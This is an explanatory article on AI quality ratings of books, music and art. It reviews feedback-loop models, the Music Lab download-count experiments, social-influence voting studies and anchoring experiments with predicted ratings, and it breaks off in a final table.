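# AI quality ratings of books, music and art, and their effect on what gets made

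## What AI quality ratings are and how a feedback loop would work

An AI quality rating is a score or ranking that a model gives to a story, picture, song or other work to estimate how good it is or how much people will like it. Publishers use such ratings to sort manuscripts, streaming services use them to decide what to promote, and AI developers use them to choose what their next models learn from.

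The story-sharing platform Wattpad used an AI quality rating in its 2018 writing competition, the Watty Awards, which drew more than 362,000 entries from nearly 300,000 writers. According to Wattpad (2018), a program called Story DNA broke each entry down into features such as sentence structure, word use and grammar, and compared it with earlier hits on the site and with classics in the public domain. Staff then reviewed the works the program had picked out and chose 600 winners, roughly one entry in 600. A story that resembled neither a past hit nor a classic may therefore never have reached a human judge.

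### Four kinds of scorer

An aesthetic predictor is a model that scores images. Its developers collect ratings from people, often on a scale of 1 to 10, and train the model to predict the average rating from the image alone. The best-known example is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which helped select the training images for the image generator Stable Diffusion. Each score estimates the average rating that the original raters would have given, so it doesn't show how much they would have disagreed. A picture that everyone rates 5 gets the same score as one that half the raters rate 1 and the other half rate 9. *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026) separates best practice in creative work from personal taste, but a single average combines the two.

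A reward model scores the output of a generator so that training can push the generator towards higher scores. Developers usually train it on comparisons: a rater sees two outputs and picks the better one. In the standard form, if outputs A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the model's estimate of the chance that a rater prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If one output scores one point higher than another, the predicted chance that people will prefer it is about 73%, and with a three-point lead it is about 95%. These predictions depend only on the gap between scores, so adding ten to every score would not change them, and a reward of 4 means nothing on its own. In *Machine culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues liken training on human feedback to a student who produces many solutions and a teacher who selects among them. The reward model takes the teacher's place when there are too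 many solutions for a person to look at.

A language-model judge does not require anyone to collect ratings. Someone prompts a general-purpose language model to score a text or to pick the better of two, and the result draws on whatever fiction, reviews and criticism the model was trained on. These scores are the hardest kind to interpret because they depend on the scale described in the prompt and do not represent the opinions of any group of readers. A text that gets an 8 with one prompt may get a 6 with another.

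A recommender predicts what each user will like from records of what users played, bought or rated. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) describes the core task as predicting how likely a user is to adopt an item. The same song therefore gets a separate score for each listener. A common method, collaborative filtering, finds users whose histories overlap and recommends to one what another liked. In its pure form, it uses no information about the work itself, so it has no basis for scoring a book nobody has opened yet.

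Commercial tools often combine several of these ideas under the word "quality". Manuscript AI, a product for publishers, gives a sales estimate from 0 to 100 and a predicted reader rating from 1 to 5 stars, checks whether the book fits its stated genre, and compares its style with that of successful books in the genre. Publishers Weekly's *Trilogy Launches AI-Powered Manuscript Assessment Tool for Publishers* gives the example of a thriller in long, flowery sentences, which would lose marks because most bestselling thrillers are not written that way. The book might still be a good thriller, but the style score measures resemblance to what has already sold, so the tool favours familiar styles even before any feedback begins.

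### The loop, link by link

*Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes a feedback loop in which users' choices train a recommender, the recommender influences what users choose next, and those choices train the next version. This loop does not include authors or musicians. Brinkmann and colleagues add them by observing that creators anticipate what will get the widest distribution. With creators included, the loop has four links, any of which can fail.

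The loop starts with selection, when someone uses a score to publish, promote or discard a work. If nobody acts on the score, selection fails. For example, the publisher Angry Robot announced in *Our open subs are different this year!* (2024) that it would sort submissions through Storywise, a portal with a grading system. *Open Submissions, Closed to AI* (Cader, 2024) reported that writers objected strongly and the publisher quickly dropped the plan.

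Next, audiences' taste has to change as well as what they consume. If a listener plays more jazz because an app puts it at the top of the screen, her taste has changed only if she would keep choosing jazz without the app. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a mathematical model by Jiang and co-workers in which a perfectly accurate recommender makes users' interests degenerate quickly, while randomness in users' choices and a larger pool of items slow the process down. The model assumes that exposure changes taste, and the size of that effect in real listeners has to be measured.

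Makers also have to adjust their work. Coral Hart, a romance novelist who publishes on Amazon's Kindle, told The Guardian that the algorithm favours authors who can bring out a new book at least once a month (relayed in Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions*, 2026). Her remark is about pace, though, and a writer can speed up without changing style.

Makers may produce different kinds of work even when they all compete for recommendations. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) represents each user and each work as a vector, a list of non-negative numbers, and assumes that the platform shows each user the work whose vector has the largest inner product with the user's own. The length of a work's vector represents its quality, and the direction represents its genre. A work of length ℓ costs ℓ^β to make,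 where β sets how steeply costs rise with quality.

Suppose two users care about entirely separate things. One work that gives each of them a value of q has length √2·q and costs 2^(β/2)·q^β. Two works that each give one user a value of q cost 2·q^β together. The shared work is therefore cheaper than the two specialised works when β is below 2 and more expensive when β is above 2. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that the market changes at the same threshold. An equilibrium in which all producers make one genre exists exactly when β is at most 2, and above that they spread out over infinitely many blends of the two tastes.

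This result depends on each user having their own score. An aesthetic predictor gives a picture one score for everybody, which in the model is equivalent to having a single user. Every producer then does best by choosing the same direction, provided length is measured in the ordinary way. A platform can also deliberately shape scores to pull creators in different directions, as in *Performative Recommendation* (2023), where a creator's score averages over the users who might want the item.

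The loop closes when the new works, and people's reactions to them, are used to train the next scorer. At Wattpad this would happen if winning stories became hits and the company then compared later entries with them. If nobody updates the scorer, the loop doesn't close. The scorer can still push makers in one direction for years, but its own standard will not change. Outsiders can rarely check whether the loop has closed. Pedreschi and colleagues note that researchers do not know how often platforms retrain their recommenders. To observe the loop, they would need the recommendations users saw, the users' reactions, and the retraining that followed, for every round. If the loop does close, a scorer's record on past data also becomes a weaker guide to what it will do next. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) argue more generally in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of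 Culture* that the models that measure a culture now also act within it, which makes the culture's course harder to forecast.

In the full loop, taste, production and the scorer's standard drift together, and each round amplifies the last. This requires all four links. If one is missing, the remaining effect is smaller but may still matter a good deal to the people involved. For example, a publisher's AI score can keep a novel out of print without changing any reader's taste.

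### Popularity counts and AI detectors

A popularity count records what people have already chosen, while a quality score is a model's estimate, which most scorers can produce before anyone has chosen the work. The online publisher Inkitt uses something close to a popularity count. It tracks readers' traffic and attention and publishes the most popular and engaging works, according to Electric Literature's *The Next Novel You Read May Have Been Chosen by a Computer*. Tencent Music uses something closer to a quality score, a model that predicts the market potential of tracks, as Music Business Worldwide's *Tencent Music's AI-powered tech can predict the next hit song* reported from the company's annual filing. The distinction is less clear when developers train a scorer on sales or plays, because its scores then reflect whatever made those works popular, including marketing. But a popularity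 count creates a direct feedback loop, since each choice raises the number that the next person sees, whereas a model's score for a finished song may not change until someone retrains the model.

The difference matters when reading the evidence, because some of the best experiments on feedback use counts. In *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets*, Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) had 1,008 people take turns altering small black-and-white pixel images. Each participant looked at up to 12 recent images, chose one, changed between 1 and 24 of its 256 pixels and added the result to the collection. The researchers told participants to maximise the chance that later participants would choose their image. They ran 128 separate collections for 60 rounds each, and in half of them participants could see how often others had chosen each image.

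Visible counts made the collections less diverse, whether the researchers compared the images' ancestry, pixels or meaning. Participants favored images that were already popular. Their edits also had 16% lower odds of turning an image into something fundamentally new and 18% higher odds of merely extending an existing pattern. Separate raters found the images less aesthetic and less creative for most of the run, although the gap narrowed and may have reversed in the last dozen rounds. So displaying a number can change both what people select and what they create within one experiment. But this number accurately recorded other people's choices, and participants had a direct reason to care about it, whereas they might well ignore a rating from a model.

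An AI detector differs from a quality rating because it estimates whether a machine wrote a text, not how good the text is. Its score can still determine what happens to a book, just as a quality score can. Kathleen Schmidt relayed a report of a debut novel whose deals came into doubt after one detector flagged it.

### Three measures of diversity

Whether taste has become "more uniform" depends on what one counts. A convenient yardstick is the effective number of styles. If p is the share of listening that goes to each style, then

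effective number = 1 / Σp².

Someone who splits her time equally between two styles scores 1 / (0.25 + 0.25) = 2. Someone who gives 90% to one and 10% to the other scores 1 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2, which fits the intuition that the second style hardly counts. Ecologists use the same formula for species, and political scientists use it for parties.

Individual diversity is this number for one person. For a group, it is 1 divided by the average of Σp² over the members. Aggregate diversity is the same number for everyone's listening pooled together. Aggregate diversity divided by individual diversity measures how much people differ from each other. The ratio is 1 if they all listen to the same mix, and it rises as they share less.

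Suppose one listener hears only jazz and another hears only rock. A recommender then introduces each to the other's music, and both end up listening to half jazz and half rock.

| | Individual diversity | Aggregate diversity | Difference between listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hears only jazz, the other only rock | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Both hear half jazz and half rock | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Each listener now hears a wider range of music, and jazz and rock are as popular as before, but the two people's listening has become indistinguishable. This could be called enrichment or homogenization, and both descriptions fit the numbers. *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (2024) draws the same distinction using the variance within each user's consumption, averaged over users, and the variance between users' averages. If jazz is coded as 0 and rock as 1, the example's entire variance of 0.25 moves from between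 the listeners to within them.

Aggregate diversity can also fall while individual diversity rises. Four people might each listen to only one style, with no two sharing the same one. If they all switch to an equal mix of jazz and rock, individual diversity rises from 1 to 2 and aggregate diversity falls from 4 to 2. *Social Physics* (2026) calls this pattern the "diversity paradox" and attributes it to recommender systems.

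The effective number also depends on whether p refers to styles or to single works. A thousand songs with equal audiences and the same sound have an effective number of 1,000 if p refers to works, but 1 if it refers to styles. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) looks at types of content, and notes that most recommender research in economics and management has measured the diversity of sales.

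### Rival expectations

In *Filterworld*, Kyle Chayka argues that algorithms flatten culture. As a 2024 column in The Irish Times summarised his argument, algorithms reinforce people's tastes rather than expand them. Companies that run scorers instead expect ratings to bring unknown work to notice, and Wattpad's Ashleigh Gardner credited Story DNA with "quickly finding new stories from diverse voices". A third view is that scores matter little compared with fashion and money. These causes are hard to separate; for example, Jagadeesan and colleagues mention that musicians changed the length and structure of their songs in response to both Spotify's algorithm and the way Spotify pays.

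## The Music Lab experiments: showing listeners what others chose

An experiment can separate the effect of a displayed number from the effects of fashion and money by changing the number while keeping the works and the audience the same. The best-known experiments of this kind took place on Music Lab, a website that researchers at Columbia University ran in 2004 and 2005. Only some visitors could see how often others had downloaded each song. Because the site displayed download counts rather than AI quality ratings, applying the results to AI ratings requires some further assumptions.

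### Running the same market eight times

Success in music and publishing is hard to predict. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, recall that eight publishers rejected the first Harry Potter book. It may have succeeded because readers were always going to love it, or because it had a lucky start. Sales figures can't show which, because the book only came out once.

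In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) got round this by running the same market several times. They recruited 14,341 participants, mostly American teenagers from the website Bolt, and chose 48 songs by obscure bands. A college radio DJ and Bolt's music editor recognised none of the bands. Participants saw a menu of band names and song titles and could play any song. They rated each song they played from one to five stars and could then download it for free.

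The researchers assigned a fifth of the participants to an independent condition, where the menu showed only the names. They randomly assigned everyone else to one of eight separate "worlds", where the menu also showed how many earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero, and nobody could see the counts from another world.

The team ran this design twice. The first experiment used a weak display, a grid of songs in a different random order for each participant, with the download count beside each title. The second used a strong display, a single column with the most downloaded songs at the top, which made popularity much harder to miss. But people tend to click on the top of a list whatever the reason for its order. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the data and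 found that position mattered to participants even when they saw no counts, so some of the effect of the strong display is probably due to layout.

### Inequality and unpredictability

The researchers measured a song's success by its market share. If song i has d_i downloads, its share is

m_i = d_i / Σ_k d_k.

They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. Because market shares add up to 1, it simplifies to

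G = Σ_i Σ_j |m_i − m_j| / (2S),

where S is the number of songs. G is 0 if all 48 songs do equally well and 47/48, or about 0.98, if one song takes every download. Salganik and colleagues found the same pattern with the Herfindahl index, the sum of squared shares that also underlies the effective number. Greater inequality here therefore means lower aggregate diversity, counted over songs rather than styles.

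Unpredictability measures how much a song's fate differs between worlds. For song i it is

u_i = the average of |m_i,j − m_i,k| over all pairs of worlds j and k,

and the overall figure U is the average of u_i over all songs. Eight worlds make 28 pairs. If a song takes 10% of downloads in one world and 2% in another, that pair contributes 0.08. The independent condition had only one world, but with about 1,400 people it was twice the size of the others. The researchers split it at random into halves 1,000 times and compared the halves, to find out how much two groups would differ by chance alone.

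A song's market share in the independent condition, where people saw no counts, also served as a measure of the song itself, because it reflects what this audience would choose without social influence. The 2006 paper called this share "quality", but Salganik and Watts later preferred "appeal", since a song can be popular with an audience without being good.

### What the counts did

| | Weak display | Strong display |
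|---|---|---|
| Participants | 7,149 | 7,192 |
| Chance of playing the most popular song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance of playing a song of middling popularity | about 7% | about 5% |
| Gini coefficient in the eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

In all sixteen worlds, downloads were more unequal than in the matching independent condition, which had a Gini coefficient of only 0.19 in the second experiment. The explanation is cumulative advantage, in which a song that gets a few early downloads attracts more listeners, some of whom download it too, and its lead grows. Salganik and Watts give two reasons why people might be influenced by download counts. Nobody can try everything, so people use popularity as a rough sign of quality, and they also enjoy having music in common with others.

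The worlds also differed from one another more than chance would explain. Unpredictability was about 50% higher with the strong display than with the weak one, although this difference was not quite statistically significant (p ≈ 0.06).

Appeal predicted success only loosely. According to Salganik and colleagues, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The songs with the most appeal varied most in market share, so flops were easier to predict than hits. The researchers concluded that experts may fail to pick hits even when they judge the songs and the audience well, because the outcome also depends on who happens to choose first.

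The counts strongly affected which songs people tried, but it is less clear whether they changed how much people liked them. The typical participant played one song and downloaded none, so a count had most of its influence before the listener had heard anything. In the second experiment, people who saw counts downloaded about 40% of the songs they played and gave them 3.31 stars on average, against about 38% and 3.22 stars for people who saw none. These averages are hard to interpret because the two groups listened to different songs, but the gaps are small, which suggests the counts had at most a modest effect on liking. The songs were fixed, so Music Lab provides no evidence about how counts affect what musicians make.

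Salganik and Watts repeated the strong display with 2,930 people, in case American teenagers were unusually keen to follow one another. They recruited most of the new group by emailing participants in an earlier, unrelated study. This group was older, more male and more international than the teenagers, and listened to about twice as many songs per person. Showing the counts again made success more unequal and less predictable. Inequality was about as high as among the teenagers, but unpredictability was lower, perhaps because people who sample more songs are less likely to miss the good ones.

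The older group also favored different songs. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, finished in the bottom half in six of the teenagers' eight worlds but came fifth and sixth in the older group's two. When only the display changed, much the same songs did well. Their average ranks in the first two experiments had a correlation of 0.93, but the winners won by more when the menu put them at the top. An interface can therefore make a market more unequal without changing what its audience prefers.

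### False rankings

All of these counts were true. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts tested the effect of false ones. They let a market run normally for a while, then reversed the ranking in two worlds. The most popular song went to the bottom of the list with the lowest count, the least popular went to the top with the highest, and the songs in between swapped in the same way. New downloads then added to these false counts.

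At first, the false ranking led people to download the weaker songs more than their appeal warranted, but the very best songs recovered in the long run. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (Van de Rijt, 2019) compared the songs that had been first and last before the swap. Among the second half of participants after the swap, the song that had been first got 75 downloads and the other got 74 in one world, and in the other world they got 99 and 58. The swap had put the better song at the bottom of the list, which people had to scroll to see. In the world where the songs were one download apart, the weaker song still had more downloads over the whole period.

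The swap weakened the link between appeal and popularity, and participants downloaded fewer songs overall. A likely reason is that the list sent people to songs they didn't care for, and many left before finding one they liked. A bad ranking can therefore do harm even if the best works eventually become popular despite it.

### A single random vote

Music Lab measured what people chose to hear and keep. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, studied how people judge something they have already found. They worked with a news site where users vote comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 comments to receive one positive vote, one negative vote or no vote.

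One positive vote made the next reader 32% more likely to vote the comment up, according to MIT News. It raised the comment's final score by 25% on average and its chance of reaching a very high score by 30%. A negative vote attracted more negative votes, but other readers responded by voting the comment up, and in the long run the two reactions cancelled out.

Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, writes that similar groups of users gave a larger proportion of positive votes after the false vote, and that the team found little evidence that it had drawn in a different, more generous set of voters. At least part of the rise in a comment's score therefore came from a change in the opinions people expressed. This is closer to a change of taste than anything in the Music Lab data, although an upvote takes little effort and may not reflect a lasting preference.

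Positive votes spread for stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not for economics, IT, "fun" or general news. Watts, who was not involved in the study, asked whether users' readiness to correct negative votes was peculiar to this site. Friendly users may protect a site's comments from unfair criticism in a way that users of a book-reviewing site would not.

### Do early errors correct themselves?

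Van de Rijt accepts that people follow counts but doubts that they follow them closely enough to keep an inferior work on top. Suppose people are choosing between two works, A and B, and A is ahead, although most would prefer B if they saw no counts. A's lead can last only if the next person's chance of choosing A is at least as high as the share of people who have chosen it so far. If the chance is lower, A's share tends to fall with each new choice, and later people see a weaker signal in its favor.

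A simple rule shows how this works. Let p be the share of people who would choose A on their own, s the share who have chosen it so far, and w the weight people give to others' choices. The next person then chooses A with probability

(1 − w)·p + w·s.

In van de Rijt's example, only 15% of people would choose A on their own, but by chance 95% of the first people choose it. If the next people give equal weight to the crowd and to their own preference, 55% of them choose A. That is still a majority, but much less than 95%, so A's lead starts to shrink. Under this rule, s always drifts back towards p as long as w is below 1.

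But the drift can be very slow. After n choices, the gap between s and p is roughly proportional to n^−(1−w). Halving the gap takes four times as many choices when w is 0.5, and about a thousand times as many when w is 0.9. A song that has a few weeks to find an audience may not last long enough to benefit from the drift, and van de Rijt grants that people can gain from a false lead while it lasts.

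He then split each world's downloads in the original Music Lab data into an earlier and a later half. In 15 of the 16 worlds, the later downloads matched the independent ranking better than the earlier ones did. With the weak display, the rank correlation rose from 0.57–0.69 in the earlier half to 0.73–0.81 in the later half. A sample of the same size from people who saw no counts would have a correlation of about 0.79, so by then the counts had almost stopped distorting the order. With the strong display, the later correlation stayed below 0.79 in every world, and in one world it was lower than in the earlier half.

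This doesn't overturn the original results. Van de Rijt agrees that counts made success more unequal. The original unpredictability measure concerns the size of market shares, while his concerns their order. A song can be first in every world and still take 8% of downloads in one and 20% in another. Hashemi and colleagues also found that the choices of the first 30 participants predicted later market shares better than appeal did under the strong display, but worse under the weak one.

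To watch the process for longer, van de Rijt ran a new experiment with 5,068 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person chose between two options seven times, with pairs that included pieces of music, wallpapers and works of modern art. He gave the less popular option in each pair a false starting lead of about 93%. The first 100 people chose that option about half the time, and later people chose it less. In all seven pairs, the better option ended up ahead.

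The result changed in another version, where each participant saw only the options that two randomly chosen predecessors had picked. If both had picked the same one, the participant had no choice. The worse option now locked in for two of the seven pairs. Van de Rijt concludes that when inferior works stay on top, it is usually because people never get to try the alternatives.

Language models seem to correct themselves less reliably than people. Hashemi and colleagues repeated the Music Lab design with 13 models simulating 168,480 participants, with assigned traits such as age and musical taste. The models picked songs by title, read the lyrics of 48 new AI-generated songs and decided which to recommend. Seeing earlier recommendations moved their choices away from their independent judgments more than in the human data, about nine times as much with the weak display and four times as much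 with the strong one. Under the strong display, their later choices were on average no closer to their independent ranking than their earlier ones.

This comparison is rough, because the people heard music and downloaded it while the models read lyrics and recommended them. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level under the strong display, so newer models may herd less still. The finding matters for AI quality ratings if the model that scores a work can see how popular it is or how other models have scored it.

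### From download counts to AI ratings

People might give an AI rating less weight than a download count because it doesn't reflect the choices of listeners like them, or more weight because it looks expert. We can't tell which from the Music Lab experiments. Of the studies van de Rijt reanalysed, the closest is a wine tasting in which participants saw four fake grades before giving their own. When two wines were identical, 66% of participants ranked the one with the better grades higher, compared with the 50% expected if the grades had no influence. When the better grades went to a wine that the researchers had spoiled with vinegar, only 17% ranked it higher. Ratings seem to influence people most when the works are hard to tell apart.

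Chance also favoured different songs in different worlds. Salganik and Watts suggest that results averaged over thousands of worlds would follow appeal closely, because the accidents would cancel out. If the same AI rating appeared in every world, its mistakes would be repeated in each and would not cancel. This is an inference, since none of these experiments showed one machine score to separate audiences. Suppose that two worlds each download a single song. Variety within each world is the same whichever song it picks, but the effective number of songs across both worlds is 2 if they pick different songs and 1 if a shared rating leads them to the same one.

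Some support comes from simulations by Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2015), in *The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets*. They used a mathematical model based on the Music Lab data, in which a listener's chance of trying song i is proportional to

v·(αA_i + D_i).

Here v is the visibility of the song's place in the list, A_i is how attractive its name is, D_i is its downloads so far, and α sets how much the name counts. The researchers compared a list sorted by downloads with one arranged to maximise expected downloads, using an estimate of how likely people were to download each song once they had heard it. When attractive names and good songs were unrelated, the second list made the market almost perfectly predictable but also more unequal, with the best song getting about ten times as many downloads as the others. Total downloads also rose, so the modelled listeners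 were better off. But the quality estimates came from listeners' own behaviour and soon became accurate. Inaccurate estimates from a model could make the wrong song win just as predictably.

Because an AI rating doesn't change with each new choice, it may also lack the self-correction that van de Rijt found in counts. In his example of A and B, suppose that a mistaken AI rating favors A and influences people as much as a 95% majority would. The share of people choosing A would stay at 55% for as long as the rating stood, even though only 15% would choose it on their own.

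Everyone in this example can still choose B. When a publisher uses a score to decide which manuscripts an editor reads, the situation is closer to the version of van de Rijt's experiment in which some options disappeared from view. The news site's readers could offset an unfair negative vote because they could still see the comment, but readers can't do the same for a novel that a low score has kept out of print.

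## Experiments that show people a machine's predicted rating

Many services show each user a predicted rating, a recommender's estimate of how many stars that user will give a film or song. People tend to give answers close to a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one, and psychologists call this anchoring. If people anchor on predicted ratings, a model's mistake can change what they say they like. Researchers have tested this by inventing or altering predictions, so that the changes did not reflect other people's opinions.

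### Altered predictions for films, a sitcom and jokes

Cosley and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, asked people to rate films they had already rated. When they saw no prediction, they mostly repeated their earlier rating. When they saw a prediction one star above or below it, their new rating tended to move in the same direction. However, users could detect a system that manipulated its predictions. They were also rating from memory, and may have used the prediction to fill in what they had forgotten.

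In *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues had 206 people watch the same sitcom episode for the first time and rate it straight afterwards, so they didn't have to rate it from memory. A control group saw no prediction and gave the episode 3.22 stars on average. Everyone else saw an invented prediction of either 1.5 or 4.5 stars, supposedly tailored to them. Some saw it before the episode and some after. Others were also told that the system was still in early development.

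| When the prediction appeared | Average rating after seeing 1.5 | Average rating after seeing 4.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 | 0.70 |
| After the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 | 0.55 |
| Before the episode, from a system "in its early stages" | 2.83 | 3.08 | 0.25 |

The two predictions were three stars apart, so the 0.70 difference in viewers' ratings was about 23% of that gap. The low prediction significantly reduced ratings relative to the control group, but the high prediction did not significantly raise them.

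Next, the team built a working recommender and showed 197 people a programme they hadn't seen. Some saw the system's real prediction, some saw it raised or lowered by 1.5 stars, and some saw no prediction. The raised group's ratings averaged 0.52 stars higher than the lowered group's, which is 17% of the 3-star gap between their predictions. Raising and lowering the prediction now had effects of similar size. People who saw the real prediction gave much the same ratings as people who saw none, as expected if the predictions were roughly right on average.

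The third experiment used jokes, which allowed each person to give many ratings. After rating 50 jokes, 61 people saw 40 more with predicted ratings. The researchers had shifted 30 of those predictions by 0.5 to 1.5 stars. People's ratings moved in proportion to the shift, by 0.35 stars for each star. The correlation between the size of the shift and a person's ratings averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87, so some people followed the predictions closely and others hardly at all.

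### Do viewers agree more?

An AI quality rating is often the same for everyone who sees it, so it could reduce disagreement as well as shift the average. Suppose one viewer would give a film 2 stars and another would give it 4. A machine shows both of them a 3, and each moves 30% of the way towards it. They now report 2.3 and 3.7. The average is still 3, but the gap has shrunk from 2 stars to 1.4. The machine has homogenized the reported ratings even though it got the average right.

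The published results contain only weak signs that seeing a prediction brings people's ratings closer together. In the sitcom experiment, the standard deviation of ratings, a measure of their spread, was 0.98 without a prediction and between 0.75 and 1.07 in the six groups that saw one. Each group had about 30 people, too few to tell a modest narrowing from none. The joke experiment had far more ratings. If everyone had moved 35% of the way to the displayed number, the spread of ratings around the predictions should have fallen by 35%, but it fell by only about 10%, from 1.07 to between 0.94 and 0.97. Two likely reasons are that ratings also vary with mood and carelessness, which a prediction doesn't remove, and that people differ in how closely they follow the prediction. False predictions shifted average ratings much more clearly than they narrowed the spread.

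### What people would pay for a song

Giving a star rating costs nothing, so the team also studied how much people would pay. In *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay*, participants saw predicted ratings for digital songs and named their maximum price. The three experiments had 169 participants in total, all college students, according to the researchers' account in a magazine article that Low (2018) reposted.

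In the first experiment the ratings were random, although participants believed the system had based them on their past preferences. In the second, the researchers added errors to real predictions. In the third, participants had to listen to a sample of each song before naming a price. Regressions in the paper's appendix imply that each extra star displayed raised the price participants named by about 18%, 13% and 10% respectively. Since the effect remained after people heard a sample, it can't be due only to their not knowing what the song sounded like. The system's real estimate of a listener's taste still predicted prices much better than the displayed rating did.

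The price a person offers for something is stronger evidence of their taste than a star rating, but anchoring can affect it too. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, in *Understanding the Implications of Recommender Systems on Our Views and Behaviors*, describe an earlier experiment in which people thought about the last two digits of their social security number and then bid on products. Those with higher numbers bid 60% to 120% more, though the digits presumably hadn't changed their taste.

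Having time to explore may also weaken the effect of ratings. Researchers in Rome let people explore songs at leisure before buying them with real money, and found that star ratings, download counts and recommendations did not influence what they bought. Sales became unequal once exploring took slightly more effort.

### A changed answer or a changed taste

The sitcom experiment gives some evidence on whether a predicted rating changes viewers' taste or only the ratings they give. A prediction shown after the episode had about as much effect as one shown before, though it can't have changed what viewers felt while watching. Adomavicius and colleagues concluded that the prediction probably influences people as they decide what rating to give. It might also change how they remember the episode, but the researchers did not ask them again later.

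Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, measured users' later choices by following more than 1,000 users of MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommendation site, for six months. For each user, they took the 750 films the site would have recommended most strongly and randomly divided them into three groups. The site could recommend films in the first group. Users only answered survey questions about films in the second, which brought the titles to mind without recommending them. Films in the third group were neither recommended nor included in the survey.

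Users watched 1.2% of the films in the untouched group, 1.4% of those in the survey-only group and 3.0% of those the site could recommend. Recommendations therefore changed what people watched, and little of the increase came from reminding them that a film existed. But a recommendation combined a predicted rating with a prominent place on the site and an easy route to the film's details, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the predicted rating.

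The surveys also asked users how much they expected to like films they had not seen. When users were very unsure about a film, a recommendation moved their expectations towards the site's prediction. They may have been right to adjust, because the predictions were real and contained some information. Watching a film changed what users expected of similar films, but a recommendation alone did not. If predicted ratings alter taste, they may do so mainly by changing what people watch.

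Later data from the same site suggest that people don't simply copy the predicted rating. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, studied 26,020 ratings that members expected to give to films they said they had not seen. These matched the site's prediction, rounded to the nearest half star, 14.9% of the time, compared with 13.1% when the researchers randomly paired each member's answers with predictions for other films. Expected and predicted ratings differed by an average of 1.17 stars. These results rule out widespread copying but not anchoring, since someone who moves 30% of the way towards a predicted rating won't usually match it. Members ignored 98.8% of the prompts asking for an expected rating, so those who answered may have had unusually firm opinions.

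The members had good reason to rely on their own judgment. In the 551 cases where a member rated the film at least a day later, the member's expectation correlated at 0.69 with that rating, compared with 0.34 for the site's prediction. Better recommenders that the researchers trained reached 0.54 to 0.59. On old films with many ratings, the machines did at least as well as the members. A prediction is therefore most likely to mislead people about obscure works, where there are few ratings to learn from and the displayed number may be the only opinion available.

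### Trust in machine judgments of taste

People's attitudes to algorithms depend on the task and on experience. Chen and colleagues summarise three earlier findings. Dietvorst and co-workers found that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, while Logg and co-workers found that people preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's. Yeomans and co-workers found that a recommender predicted which jokes someone would find funny better than that person's friends and family did, yet people were still reluctant to rely on it.

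Participants in the television, joke and song experiments knew that the numbers came from a recommender and still followed them. Someone who would rather ask a friend than a machine may still be influenced by a machine's number that is already on the screen. A machine label may weaken a rating's influence, but these experiments can't show by how much, because none of them presented the same number as a human critic's.

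These experiments provide some evidence about how much a system's reputation matters. In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) report that the effect of predictions on sitcom ratings fell from 0.70 stars to 0.25 when they described the recommender as unfinished. They conclude that the effect depends on how reliable people think the system is, and so is not purely a reaction to a number. The evidence for this is weak. The smaller effect was not statistically significant, but the drop between the two effects is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

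Distrusting a machine as a judge is also different from distrusting it as an artist. A reader who dislikes AI-written poetry might still accept an AI's score for a human poet. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) examines distrust of machines as artists, and describes an earlier study in which people gave lower scores to haiku they believed were AI-generated. It is unclear whether that belief lowered the scores, because people may also decide that a poem they dislike must be by a machine.

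A language-model judge's review may affect people differently from a predicted rating. It can include reasons, which might persuade a reader who would ignore a number alone. But it usually isn't presented as a prediction of that reader's own taste, as the ratings in these experiments were.

### When an error fades and when it persists

Suppose an audience would rate a work 3.0 stars on its own, but a machine displays a predicted rating of 4.0. If viewers move 30% of the way towards the displayed number, which is within the range of the television and joke experiments, they report 3.3 on average. The later effects depend on whether the developers retrain the scorer and whether the displayed number has changed people's taste or only their answers.

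If the displayed rating changes people's answers but not their opinions, and each new prediction equals the last reported average, the machine next displays 3.3. A new audience whose actual opinion still averages 3.0 reports 3.09, which becomes the next prediction. The machine's error has fallen from 1.0 to 0.3 to 0.09. If the developers never retrain the scorer, it keeps displaying 4.0 and each audience keeps reporting 3.3, so the reported ratings stay 0.3 too high.

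The result is different if taste itself changes. Suppose the same audience returns each round and really comes to value such works at 3.3. A retrained scorer then displays 3.3, which matches the new taste, and nothing moves it back to 3.0. If the scorer is never retrained, the audience's taste moves another 30% of the remaining distance each round and gradually approaches the machine's original mistaken rating.

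| What changes | Is the scorer retrained? | Reported average over three rounds | Where it ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Yes | 3.30, 3.09, 3.03 | 3.0 |
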